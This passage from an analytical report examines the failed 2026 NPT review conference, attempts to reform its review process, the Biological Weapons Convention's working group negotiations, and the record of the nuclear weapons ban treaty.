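The weak draft may also have made failure more likely. Governments that expected real disarmament steps would have had a reason to press the United States or Iran to compromise, but in 2026 few governments had much to lose if the conference failed. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can show that a stronger text would have changed either country's position.

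Goodman's advice would be difficult to follow. Viet removed two regional disputes from the final draft, which helped with Russia but angered other delegations. The third remained because the United States would not drop it. Many parties also consider these disputes part of the treaty's business. Inspections in Iran fall under Article III, and the Arab states accepted a permanent treaty partly in return for the resolution on the Middle East. A conference could let the IAEA and the Security Council judge such cases and simply note their findings, but in 2026 even a reference to an IAEA finding caused trouble.

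### Does it matter when a conference fails?

A failed conference has no direct legal effect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the 2026 conference that all obligations under the treaty remain. Belousov said in RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) that Russia did not regard the lack of a final document as a tragedy. IAEA inspectors work under separate agreements with each country, which do not depend on such a document. They did lose track of nuclear material in Iran, but Rauf attributes this to the military strikes, which came before the conference.

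The treaty's membership history also gives little sign that failed conferences drive states away. South Africa, China and France all joined within two years of the failed 1990 conference. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, less than three years after one of the most successful conferences. No party has withdrawn since the failures of 2005, 2015 and 2022. These cases are few, however, and governments had other reasons for their choices. Successful conferences have not changed much either, since the nuclear-weapon states left many of the promises they made in 2000 and 2010 unfulfilled.

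NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) compares the conferences to the yearly UN climate talks, which are useful for dialogue and accountability even when their results are weak. However, climate negotiators usually adopt some decision, and the International Court of Justice later used two such decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement. The NPT's parties have produced nothing since 2010 that a court could use in this way, and they will have no chance to do so at a review conference before 2031.

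The most certain consequence of a conference ending without a final document is that nothing is added to the agreed record, even on points that nobody contests. In 2026 Iran argued that the American nuclear weapons in Europe violate Articles I and II, while NATO countries said the arrangement is consistent with the treaty. The parties also disagreed about how to treat attacks on safeguarded facilities. Neither question has an agreed answer, so each government continues to act on its own reading, though a successful conference might not have settled these disputes either.

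It is harder to establish whether the treaty is also losing authority. Elbahtimy argues that treaties depend on continued political support as well as their wording, and that three failures in a row leave the NPT weaker. *The NPT after New York* (2026), an analysis from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes how this could happen. Non-nuclear-weapon states find it harder to justify their own restraint when the nuclear powers modernise their arsenals. That would be a concern whatever the conferences produced. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime" on the day it happened, but less than two weeks later said the conference had achieved its objectives.

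Attendance is one of the few things that outsiders can measure. In 1995, 174 of 179 parties (97 per cent) took part in the decision to extend the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute. In 2026 about 130 of 191 (68 per cent) attended. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because governments had a special reason to come in 1995, when the treaty's survival was at stake, but it is still consistent with waning interest. If governments cited the failure of the review process to justify a withdrawal, a new weapons programme or a widespread refusal of inspections, that would be stronger evidence of lost authority, but this has not happened yet.

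### Attempts to reform the review process

The 2022 conference reached no agreement on substance but set up a working group to improve the review process. The group met in Vienna in July 2023 and did not agree on any recommendations. In May 2025 the chair of the last preparatory meeting proposed a decision on improving the process, but the parties did not adopt it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

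The most promising idea in 2026 was to make the five nuclear-weapon states answer questions about their reports. The 13 steps and the 2010 action plan already called for reports but did not provide for a discussion in which other governments could challenge those reports. Viet's third revision would have given each of the five its own session at every review conference. UNODA would have collected questions from other governments and circulated them in advance, making evasive answers easier to notice.

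The final draft weakened this plan by limiting it to the next review cycle, dropping the requirement for an "interactive discussion", and holding the sessions in a "private plenary". Elbahtimy thinks this probably meant excluding international organisations and campaign groups. A private session could still have been useful, since officials may speak more frankly without an audience, but outsiders could not have compared the answers with what the five did afterwards. Because the plan covered only one cycle, governments would have had to negotiate it again for the following one.

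Viet later listed the reporting plan among the conference's results, saying that the five had essentially agreed to it. But they had at most been willing to accept it as part of a larger text, and two of them then refused to adopt it on its own.

The Netherlands and several other countries proposed a different reform, with two preparatory meetings instead of three and the next review conference in 2030, which they argued would be more efficient. Rauf calls the proposal an underhand attempt to change the 1995 decision on the review process and to shield NATO countries from scrutiny, but he offers no evidence of that motive. Fewer preparatory meetings would have left less time to question the nuclear-weapon states, although the next full review would also have come a year earlier. The proposal failed for lack of consensus.

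The 2026 conference also tested two simpler remedies, a shorter document and an earlier draft. Rauf had suggested in 2021 that a concise document would have better prospects than one with 150 or more paragraphs, and other observers had long complained that drafts came too late. Viet had a draft in the second week and later provided an eight-page text. These changes probably helped the parties get as close as they did, but they could not settle a dispute between two governments at war.

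In 1985 the parties adopted a final declaration that recorded disagreements, attributing some views to "many" or "some" states. This method might have been more useful in 2026, when delegates could have used it to report both the concern about Iran's safeguards breaches and the condemnation of the attacks. Such passages would have allowed the rest of the document to pass, although they do not express an agreed interpretation and Washington might have rejected them as too weak.

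The five nuclear-weapon states do not need a consensus decision to carry out the reporting plan. Any of them could present a report and take questions in public at the next preparatory meeting, which opens in Vienna on 10 July 2028.

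## Work between conferences under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC's parties deadlocked over inspections in 2001 and responded by meeting every year between review conferences, in what diplomats call the intersessional programme. Each review conference decides what the meetings will discuss, and the next one decides what to do with the results. The programme has kept governments working together for more than twenty years, but they have rarely let its meetings decide anything of substance.

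### The protocol that failed

In 1991 the parties asked government experts to study whether it was possible to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993. A majority of parties then called a special conference, which met in 1994 and set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group. By spring 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft protocol of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required governments to declare certain biodefence sites, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, and allowed a new international organisation to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

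The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said that rewording would not help. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator, while inspectors might learn the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection is serious, because a small weapons programme can pass for vaccine research. But the protocol would have given other governments a way to get inspectors into a suspicious site, which they still lack.

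The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped it. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that the group could have continued, as several delegations wanted, if it had not required consensus. A protocol without the United States would have been much weaker, but it would have bound the governments that joined.

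The dispute then spread to the Fifth Review Conference. On its last scheduled day, 7 December 2001, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Many governments, including close allies, refused, and Tóth, who was also president of the conference, suspended the conference for a year. When delegates returned in November 2002, he offered them a short programme of yearly meetings, without the protocol, to accept or reject as a whole, and they accepted it. Nobody has formally ended the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, but the group has not met since 2001.

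### The yearly meetings

Under the first programme, experts met for two weeks each summer and diplomats for one week late in the year. Their task was to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on topics the parties had chosen in advance. They could, for example, compare national laws on dangerous germs, but could not require any country to pass one.

| Years | Task | Power to decide | Result |
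|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Discuss set topics, such as laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists | None | Ideas for the 2006 declaration |
| 2007–2010 | Discuss further topics, such as national laws and disease surveillance | None | Shared advice, now with a support unit to organise the work |
| 2012–2015 | Discuss cooperation, science and national laws every year, and other topics in turn | None | Ideas for the 2016 declaration, but no agreement on what to do next |
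| 2017 | Agree on a programme for the following years | The programme itself | A programme for 2018–2020 |
| 2018–2020 | Hold five short expert meetings a year | Budget and management | Few agreed conclusions, but several proposals for 2022 |
| 2023–2026 | Recommend ways to strengthen the convention | Recommendations only | Pending in early December 2026 |

The 2006 conference also created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), with three staff. In 2011 the parties told the unit to run a database that matches requests for help with offers, but gave it no extra posts. Several delegations think governments make too little use of the database. The 2022 conference added one post, but the unit is still so small that during the talks of December 2025 an intern edited the draft on the screen as delegates proposed amendments.

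In 2016 the parties adopted a full declaration but agreed on almost nothing for the years ahead. They renewed the ISU's mandate and decided to meet once a year, but did not agree on what the meetings should do. They left that question to the Meeting of States Parties in December 2017, which adopted the programme for 2018 to 2020, according to CBW Events. Because the parties had given a yearly meeting the power to decide this one question, they went one year without a programme instead of five.

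### What lapses by default

The convention has no end date, so the ban on biological weapons would remain in force however many conferences failed. The arrangements the parties have added since 1975 are less secure.

| Arrangement | If a review conference agrees on nothing |
|---|---|
| Ban on biological weapons | Stays in force |
| Consultations under Article V and complaints to the Security Council | Remain available |
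| Yearly reports | Remain a political commitment, but without a unit to send reminders |
| ISU | Closes when its mandate ends |
| Yearly meetings | End with the last one the parties have scheduled |

The ISU's mandate was due to end at the 2022 review conference, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). Every conference since 2006 has renewed it. The pressure to agree favours the governments that value the unit least, because they can ask for a concession in return for renewing it, while those that depend on it for training have little leverage.

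This problem explains why delegates disagreed in February 2026 about how long two proposed permanent bodies, one on science and one on international cooperation, should last. Some wanted each review conference to renew them, while others wanted them to continue until a conference decided to end them. Because conferences work by consensus, any one government could close a body under the first rule by refusing to renew it, or keep it open under the second by refusing to end it. The second rule would give the BWC something close to a permanent institution, but it would also make a useless body hard to abolish, which is a fair reason for hesitation among governments that have to pay for it.

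### The bargain of 2022

The Ninth Review Conference opened in Geneva in November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. One member of the Eastern European group had blocked Russia's nominations for conference posts, so Russia left the group and declared itself a regional group of one. Russia interrupted Ukraine's statement four times with points of order, but the president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, let Ukraine continue each time.

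Agreement also became easier after the American official Bonnie Jenkins proposed in 2021 a working group that could consider measures to "enhance assurance of compliance". Canada and the Netherlands then proposed text for an expert group on the subject. Several Western governments now openly supported verification, having said little about it while they expected Washington to oppose it.

Most governments also wanted a regular review of scientific developments. Many developing countries wanted a body to help carry out Article X, on peaceful cooperation, and CBW Events considers this body the key to the eventual consensus. The conference promised both, but only in outline. In the last week, delegates removed more and more detail from the science text to keep every government's support. In the final text, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" each body, which left the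 decision to establish them for later.

The conference gave the job of working out the details to a new Working Group open to all parties. It was also to propose measures on seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- emergency assistance under Article VII
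- organisation, institutions and finance

The BWC Working Group received 15 working days a year for four years, and the conference encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. Its mandate, quoted in its draft report, is to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects". This broad wording helped everyone accept the mandate, but it also made it hard to move any topic ahead of the others.

The parties adopted these decisions without an article-by-article review. Delegates reviewing Articles V and VI would have had to describe Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine, on which governments had failed to agree two months earlier. By omitting the review, delegates probably saved the plan for future work. Bencini later said that the conference had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The conference did put verification back on the agenda, but the parties had not yet agreed on any method of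 verification.

States parties also kept the consensus rule that had stopped the Ad Hoc Group. Under the 2022 decision, the Working Group "will conduct its work by consensus" (CBW Events, 2024). It therefore follows a stricter rule than the conference that would adopt its recommendations, which can vote as a last resort.

### Russia's objection in December 2024

By late 2024 the chair, Frederico Meyer, wanted to set up the science and cooperation bodies without waiting for the other topics. Under his plan, the group would recommend a special conference in 2025 to establish them, then continue discussing verification and the other topics. The plan had wide support, and delegates expected to negotiate late into the night of Thursday 12 December.

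Russia stopped the talks that evening. According to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), the objection concerned whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions also applied to the two bodies. Under Russia's reading, the group had to finish all its work before either body could be established.

Bencini, who had presided over the conference that adopted the text, disagreed with this reading, as did the 39 governments, including the United States, that sponsored a paper on the subject. Guthrie (2024) adds that the schedule the parties agreed on in 2023 set aside days for the two bodies only in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the parties expected to settle the details early. The schedule is good evidence against Russia's position but not proof, because a group can discuss a subject early and still report on everything together. Russia may also have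 had a bargaining motive. It has long called for a binding verification agreement, and governments that already had the bodies they wanted would have had less reason to keep negotiating one.

The timing of Russia's objection is harder to defend. Governments had been discussing the plan for months, and several delegations asked why Russia had not raised it earlier. The next morning Meyer told delegations that if they waited to finish every item, the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old". CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints the whole speech and calls it the most furious Guthrie had seen in international diplomacy. Nearly 40 delegations spoke, most to express regret. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report.

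By custom, delegates do not publicly name a government that objected in private talks. Belgium asked for the objecting state to be named or to repeat its objection openly. Meyer then closed the meeting, and Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate to speak. In its UN yearbook, UNODA attributes the objection only to "One State party". The custom makes it easier for governments to speak frankly and change their positions, but also to block an agreement.

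A special conference offered a way around the objection. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the depositaries would convene one if a majority of parties asked for it, as a majority had in the 1990s. France prepared a declaration for governments to sign. A majority was then 94 of the 187 parties, while the paper on the mandate had 39 sponsors. A special conference would also have needed consensus to reach a result, unless the parties were willing to hold the first substantive vote in the convention's history. By the end of August 2025, a special conference would have come too close to the 2027 review conference to be of much use.

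### How 93.5 per cent of a text can be agreed

After the breakdown, Meyer stayed on as chair and tried to write a single document covering everything. In December 2025, delegates began reading a 29-page draft aloud, paragraph by paragraph. They reached page 8 on the second day and page 9 on the third. By Friday evening they had started page 21, and Meyer estimated that they had accepted about half of the text. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025.

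In the draft, green marks text that delegates have accepted in a formal meeting, and yellow marks text they have accepted only in informal talks. Unmarked text is still open, and square brackets enclose proposals that some governments oppose.

Even green text is provisional, because no part is agreed until the whole text is agreed. Diplomats call this provisional acceptance *ad referendum*. It lets a government give way on one paragraph before it knows what it will get in another, but it also means the group cannot publish only the green parts.

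Yellow text is weaker still. On the first morning of the August 2026 session, Meyer expected to turn a large amount of yellow text green, but a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others then objected to more. Meyer asked why governments sent delegates to informal talks if they would not accept the results, and ended the day early. The talks went better after the chair moved the disputes into small groups. According to CBW Events, the ISU calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow by the end of the week, up from 75 per cent in February.

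This percentage measures the amount of text, so a paragraph listing the dates of past meetings counts as much as one of the same length on verification. Delegates settle the easy passages first, and Meyer warned in February that what remained "may be the most difficult parts". The 2001 conference gives another reason for caution, since Tóth described its draft declaration as 95 per cent ready on the day the talks broke off.

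To limit obstruction, Meyer used a rule suggested by Canada under which the group dropped any amendment that no other delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto", Meyer told delegates. The rule saved time, but it affected cooperative governments too. Germany lost an amendment this way, and when it found supporters the next day, Meyer refused to reopen the paragraph. The rule does not apply at the last step, when a single objection can still defeat the whole report.

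A meeting can run out of time even if no delegation objects. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation in December 2025, and Guthrie could not tell whether it was drafting carefully or deliberately trying to use up the time.

### What still divides the parties

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the draft's general direction. A week before the August 2026 session, their ministers met and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. The United States has also stood alone on several points, so the dispute is not simply between Iran and Russia and everyone else.

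All sides accept that the 2027 conference should set up another working group, open to every party, to address verification. The plan discussed in August 2025 would give it 20 days a year. The United States wanted the group to look only at Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Others replied that later articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on transfers. Some wanted it to cover "all provisions", including Article X. A system for detecting weapons programmes would then also examine whether rich countries share their technology, which exporting countries have reason to resist.

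Governments also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Some argue that a voluntary system cannot work because a violator would decline to take part. Others want a binding core supplemented by voluntary measures. The 2022 mandate left the question open by referring to "possible legally-binding measures", and in February the Dutch facilitator concluded that the chair's text, which repeated this phrase, was still the best basis for further work. In August the United States questioned the draft's references to binding measures, although delegates agreed on most of the subjects that the new group could discuss. President Donald Trump has separately proposed an artificial intelligence system to verify compliance with the convention. American officials presented the idea in Geneva in December 2025 but left many details open.

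The parties disagree over how to fund the cooperation body. India noted that the original idea was a fund to which every party would have to contribute, and that governments had already weakened this to voluntary donations for the sake of consensus. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa said that its financial rules make voluntary payments difficult, but that it could pay a fixed share. In August the United States opposed accepting money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not give money itself if the EU could not contribute. If these positions do not change, the fund could have very little money.

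States also disagree about who may take decisions between review conferences. Many governments want the yearly Meeting of States Parties to oversee the new bodies and settle questions that a review conference leaves open, as it did in 2017. Others want to reserve such decisions for review conferences, and some insist on consensus inside the new bodies as well. In August, Meyer set both questions aside, together with economic sanctions, so that states could make progress on the rest of the text. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the old dispute over transfer controls also remains unresolved.

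The Meetings of States Parties have struggled to use even their present powers. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, Russia's objections to the arrangements for observers prevented the parties from adopting rules of procedure. Each meeting therefore did little more than set dates for the next year, and the parties have not properly discussed the ISU's annual reports since 2022. The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia.

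National policy can also change during a long negotiation. In 2022 the United States supported endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct that China promotes. In December 2025 it would not endorse them unless the text also mentioned other guidelines, and the following August it proposed deleting the reference. China had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and said it could make no further concessions. The guidelines are voluntary, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about giving China credit.

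### The tenth session

The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The session's result is still pending, as is that of the Meeting of States Parties, which is scheduled for 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

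Even if the group completes its report, it can only recommend the new bodies. The 2027 conference would have to adopt the recommendations by consensus, and any government could reopen a paragraph there. Meyer has warned that the report must be specific enough for that conference to act on at once. Otherwise, the conference might only start a process whose results would have to wait for the next one, in 2032. Governments would also have to fund the first phase, which early estimates put at two to three times the convention's present budget, while many finance ministries allow no growth in payments to international bodies.

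If the group fails, the review conference will have to take up the disputes along with its normal work. On his last working day in Geneva, in August, Bencini warned delegates that the whole process "risks imploding" and that they would not get the 2022 bargain again.

### Institution-building or activity in place of decisions?

On the more generous reading of this record, governments have been building an institution slowly because they could not do so quickly. Experts discussed codes of conduct in 2005, and the parties later included them in their declarations. The ISU began with three posts and has helped many more governments to report. Verification returned to the agenda after two decades. Bencini calls the two proposed bodies a first step towards the "more solid institutional framework" that the convention lacks.

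A harsher reading is that the meetings give governments something to do while they avoid decisions. Every programme since 2002 has included cooperation under Article X, yet the argument over export controls has barely changed. On verification, the main result of the Working Group's sixty days would be another working group, with about eighty days. The meetings also lose expertise because diplomats change posts every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, Guthrie thought, perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still attending.

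The harsher reading is right about verification, where the parties have less on paper now than the draft protocol offered in 2001. It is less convincing as an explanation for this, because the United States rejected the protocol before the yearly meetings began, and there is little sign that governments would have negotiated a new one if they had stopped meeting. The meetings may have made delay more comfortable, since a government under pressure could always point to the next session. But without them, governments would have had no obvious place to take up verification again when American policy changed in 2021.

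The programme has worked best where agreement required little of governments, such as on training, reporting and a small secretariat. It has achieved much less where agreement would limit what governments may do or force them to reveal more. Patience is therefore a reasonable strategy for building services, but the record gives little reason to expect that it will lead to inspections.

The two proposed bodies are a useful test of whether the slow approach can produce something that one government cannot end. It will have done so if the 2027 conference creates them and lets them continue without a new consensus every five years. Guthrie doubts that many parties would pay for four more years of talks if the Working Group fails, and some delegates already mention doing the work under the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead.

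## The nuclear ban treaty as a way around NPT deadlock

In 2017 most of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states negotiated a second treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for every state that joins it. This method can be called exit from a forum. When some members of a treaty block a question, others take it to a body where no single government has a veto, without withdrawing from the treaty.

In earlier attempts, moving to a new forum did not remove every veto. Supporters of the test ban and of the Middle East zone turned to the UN General Assembly, but a few holdouts still prevent the test ban from taking effect, and Israel stayed away when talks on the zone began. Governments planning to leave a deadlocked forum therefore need to look for vetoes at every stage, including the new treaty's entry into force.

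### From one sentence to a treaty

The process that led to the ban treaty began with a sentence the nuclear-weapon states had accepted. In the forward-looking part of the 2010 final document, the NPT's parties expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Under the consensus rule, any of the five nuclear-weapon states could have kept these words out. They probably saw little harm in them, since the sentence set no task or deadline. But it gave other governments an agreed reason to discuss nuclear weapons as a danger to civilians everywhere, and Austria or Mexico can speak on that subject with as much authority as Russia.

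Sixteen governments made a joint statement on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2012, and by the 2015 review conference 159 had endorsed a similar one. Norway held a conference in Oslo in March 2013 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and food supplies. Mexico held another in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December. Attendance rose from 127 states to 146 and then 158. Delegates did not negotiate a text at any of the conferences. Each host published a summary on its own authority, so a government that disliked the direction of the talks could argue or stay away but could not stop them. The five nuclear-weapon states boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and the United Kingdom attended the third.

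At the Vienna conference, Austria also pledged in its own name to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". The gap was that no global treaty banned nuclear weapons for all its parties, as treaties already did for biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear powers denied that there was a legal gap. More than 100 other governments had individually joined what became the Humanitarian Pledge by the time the 2015 NPT conference failed.

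That year states began to argue openly over which decision rule to use. The failed NPT draft had recommended a working group on disarmament that would decide by consensus. In the autumn Mexico and its partners got the General Assembly to set up a working group under the Assembly's ordinary rules, which allow votes. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. In August 2016 Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, called for a vote on the group's report. The group adopted the report, which recommended negotiations on a ban, by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

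| Step | How governments decided | Could one government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the 2010 final document | Consensus | Yes |
| Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna conferences | The host issued a summary | No |
| Humanitarian Pledge | Each government joined for itself | No |
| Working group, August 2016 | Majority vote, 68 to 22 | No |
| General Assembly, December 2016 | Majority vote, 113 to 35 | No |
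| Negotiating conference, July 2017 | Two-thirds vote, 122 to 1 | No |
| Entry into force, January 2021 | Ratification by any 50 states | No |

The General Assembly's main disarmament committee approved the negotiations in October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed this in December in resolution 71/258. According to the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*, the resolution also required the conference to follow the Assembly's own rules of procedure, which allow a two-thirds majority to decide questions of substance. More than 100 states attended an organisational meeting in February 2017. *States discuss rules for nuclear ban negotiations* (Pytlak and Acheson, 2017) reports that Ireland appealed there to the absent governments to join the talks.

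The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, and its government went under pressure from parliament. On 7 July 2017 the Dutch delegation cast the only vote against the treaty and Singapore abstained, as Tabirian (2017) reported in *Global Nuke Ban Adopted at U.N*. Under the NPT's usual practice of deciding by consensus, the Dutch objection alone would have blocked adoption.

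### What the treaty prohibits

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (NPT Briefing Book, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026) does not distinguish between states that have nuclear weapons and states that do not. Article 1 forbids every party to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use them. It also forbids parties to let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do anything the treaty prohibits. The last two rules matter most to American allies. A NATO country that joined would have to send away any American nuclear bombs it hosts, and could hardly keep helping to plan their use.

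A nuclear-armed state can disarm before it joins and then have the result verified, or join first and destroy its weapons under an agreed plan. The treaty left the deadlines to the parties' first meeting. In 2022 that meeting gave a nuclear-armed state up to ten years to destroy its weapons, with one possible extension of up to five years, and gave host countries 90 days to remove another state's weapons. These limits are legally binding, unlike most conference decisions under the NPT, because the treaty gave the meeting the power to set them. They have had no effect yet, since no party has nuclear weapons.

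Verification is less developed. The treaty calls for a "competent international authority" to verify disarmament, but in 2022 the parties decided only to keep discussing what it should be. A nuclear-armed government could reasonably want to know who would inspect it before it promised to disarm. The parties can reply that no such government is about to join, so designing detailed inspections now would mean guessing what inspectors would have to check.

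The ban treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the same basic IAEA inspections as the NPT does. Critics wanted it to require the stronger inspections that many countries have accepted since the 1990s. It requires these only of states that had already accepted them when they joined, which may not go back to weaker ones. This is stricter than the NPT, which has no such rule.

The drafters also avoided some of the procedural traps in the older treaty.

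| | NPT | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the parties | A review conference every five years, after preparatory meetings | A meeting every two years and a review conference every six |
| Decisions on substance | Consensus in practice, though the rules allow a vote | The treaty does not require consensus |
| Votes needed to approve an amendment | 96 of 191, including 33 states with a veto | 50 of 75, with no vetoes |
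| Ratifications to bring it into force | 96, including the same 33 | 38 |
| Notice before withdrawal | Three months | Twelve months, or longer if the state is then at war |

The ban treaty's parties could vote from the start because Article 8 applied the rules of the 2017 conference until they adopted their own. The treaty still shares a weakness with the older treaties, in that up to 37 of today's parties could remain under the old text when an amendment took effect.

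### Who has joined

The treaty had 75 parties in December 2026, so at least 47 of the 122 governments that voted for it had not joined. The NPT Briefing Book's list of ratifications shows that growth has slowed. The treaty had 51 parties at the end of 2020, and 17 more states joined in the next two years, but only seven have joined since.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, nor have Japan, South Korea, Australia or any NATO member. Support is uneven even among the governments that obtained the 13 disarmament steps in 2000. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have joined, Brazil has signed but not ratified, and Egypt and Sweden have not signed. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 and joined NATO in 2024.

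### The first review conference

The parties to the ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, six months after the NPT review conference failed there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify the ban treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus.

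The parties' main practical result was a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. It will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer money. The parties put off creating a trust fund for victims and for cleaning up test sites, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). They had first agreed to study such a fund in 2022 and decided to advance the work at their 2025 meeting, according to UNODA's *Treaty overview*. Working outside the NPT removed the nuclear powers' veto, but the parties still had to find the money themselves. The BWC's members are having similar trouble with their proposed cooperation fund.

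The declaration is far blunter than anything an NPT conference could adopt. In it, the ban treaty's parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also warned about artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems and called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The first draft at the NPT conference had also referred to human control, but the United Nations reported that the fourth draft did not. However, none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the ban treaty conference.

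This absence also helps explain why they reached consensus. The United Nations' *Provisional rules of procedure of the Meeting of States Parties* (2022) allow states outside the treaty to attend as observers, but observers have no part in decisions. A consensus among governments that already reject nuclear weapons is much easier to reach than one that has to include Russia and the United States, and it is weaker evidence of what the world will accept.

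Interest in the meeting was still considerable. Besides the 75 parties, the Daily Sitka Sentinel counts 26 states that have signed the treaty and 46 other observers, or 147 in all. About 130 had taken part in the NPT conference that spring. The comparison makes the ban treaty look somewhat stronger than it is, because sending a delegate for one week costs less than for four, and an observer promises nothing by attending.

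### Does the ban strengthen Article VI?

Supporters argue that the ban carries out Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament. In their 2022 declaration, the ban treaty's parties called the prohibition "a necessary and effective measure" related to disarmament. The argument has some force, because a world without nuclear weapons would need a rule against building them again, and Article VI does not require the nuclear powers to propose it. When the ban was adopted in 2017, the other states had been waiting 47 years for the five nuclear powers to lead.

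But the ban treaty binds only the states that join it. It cannot count as a subsequent agreement on what Article VI means, because more than 110 NPT parties have not accepted it. At most, a court could treat it as supplementary evidence of how some NPT parties read the article. The same limit applies to the 2023 declaration by the ban treaty's parties. Project Ploughshares' *An indictment of non-compliance* reads the declaration as a finding by 69 NPT parties that the five nuclear-weapon states are breaching Article VI. No NPT conference has agreed on such a finding, and the five states do not have to accept this one.

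In 2022 the parties also said they wanted to build a "peremptory norm" against nuclear weapons, meaning a rule of general international law from which no state may exempt itself. Under the Vienna Convention, the international community of states as a whole has to accept such a rule. Not every government has to agree, but it is hard to see how the rule could meet this requirement while nine nuclear-armed states and about 30 allies openly reject it.

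The stronger case for the ban is therefore political. Supporters expect it to make nuclear weapons less respectable, so that banks stop financing them and voters in allied countries start to question them. There is some evidence of this in finance. In January 2018 the Dutch civil servants' pension fund ABP, one of the largest in Europe, decided to sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons, and cited the new treaty among its reasons. There has been no visible effect on the weapons programmes. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which promoted the ban, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024.

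ICAN's Melissa Parke told reporters at the review conference that the ban treaty had influenced the nuclear powers. The United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had just widened its law on compensating victims of its tests. The timing may support her claim, but years of campaigning by veterans in both countries and politicians in French Polynesia could explain the decisions equally well. Both measures also concern past tests. Current policy has moved in the other direction, with Britain and France allowing themselves larger stockpiles and Finland and Sweden joining NATO, a nuclear alliance.

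### Does it divide the NPT?

On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint statement that the ban "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Banning the Bomb*). They called joining it incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The two are incompatible, as the drafters intended. The claim about peace is much harder to test, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

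A related objection is that the ban puts pressure on the wrong governments. Campaigners can lobby parliaments in Berlin or The Hague but not in Pyongyang, so if the treaty worked, it would weaken Western alliances first. The concern is serious, but no ally has joined, so this has not happened so far. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands attended the parties' first meeting only as observers.

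The record gives less support to the charge that the ban treaty splits the NPT's membership. The 2015 review conference failed two years before the ban treaty existed, and the 2022 and 2026 conferences failed over Ukraine and Iran. No party to the ban has left the NPT, and in 2022 the ban's parties called the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation. The ban is better understood as a result of the quarrel over disarmament, which began decades earlier.

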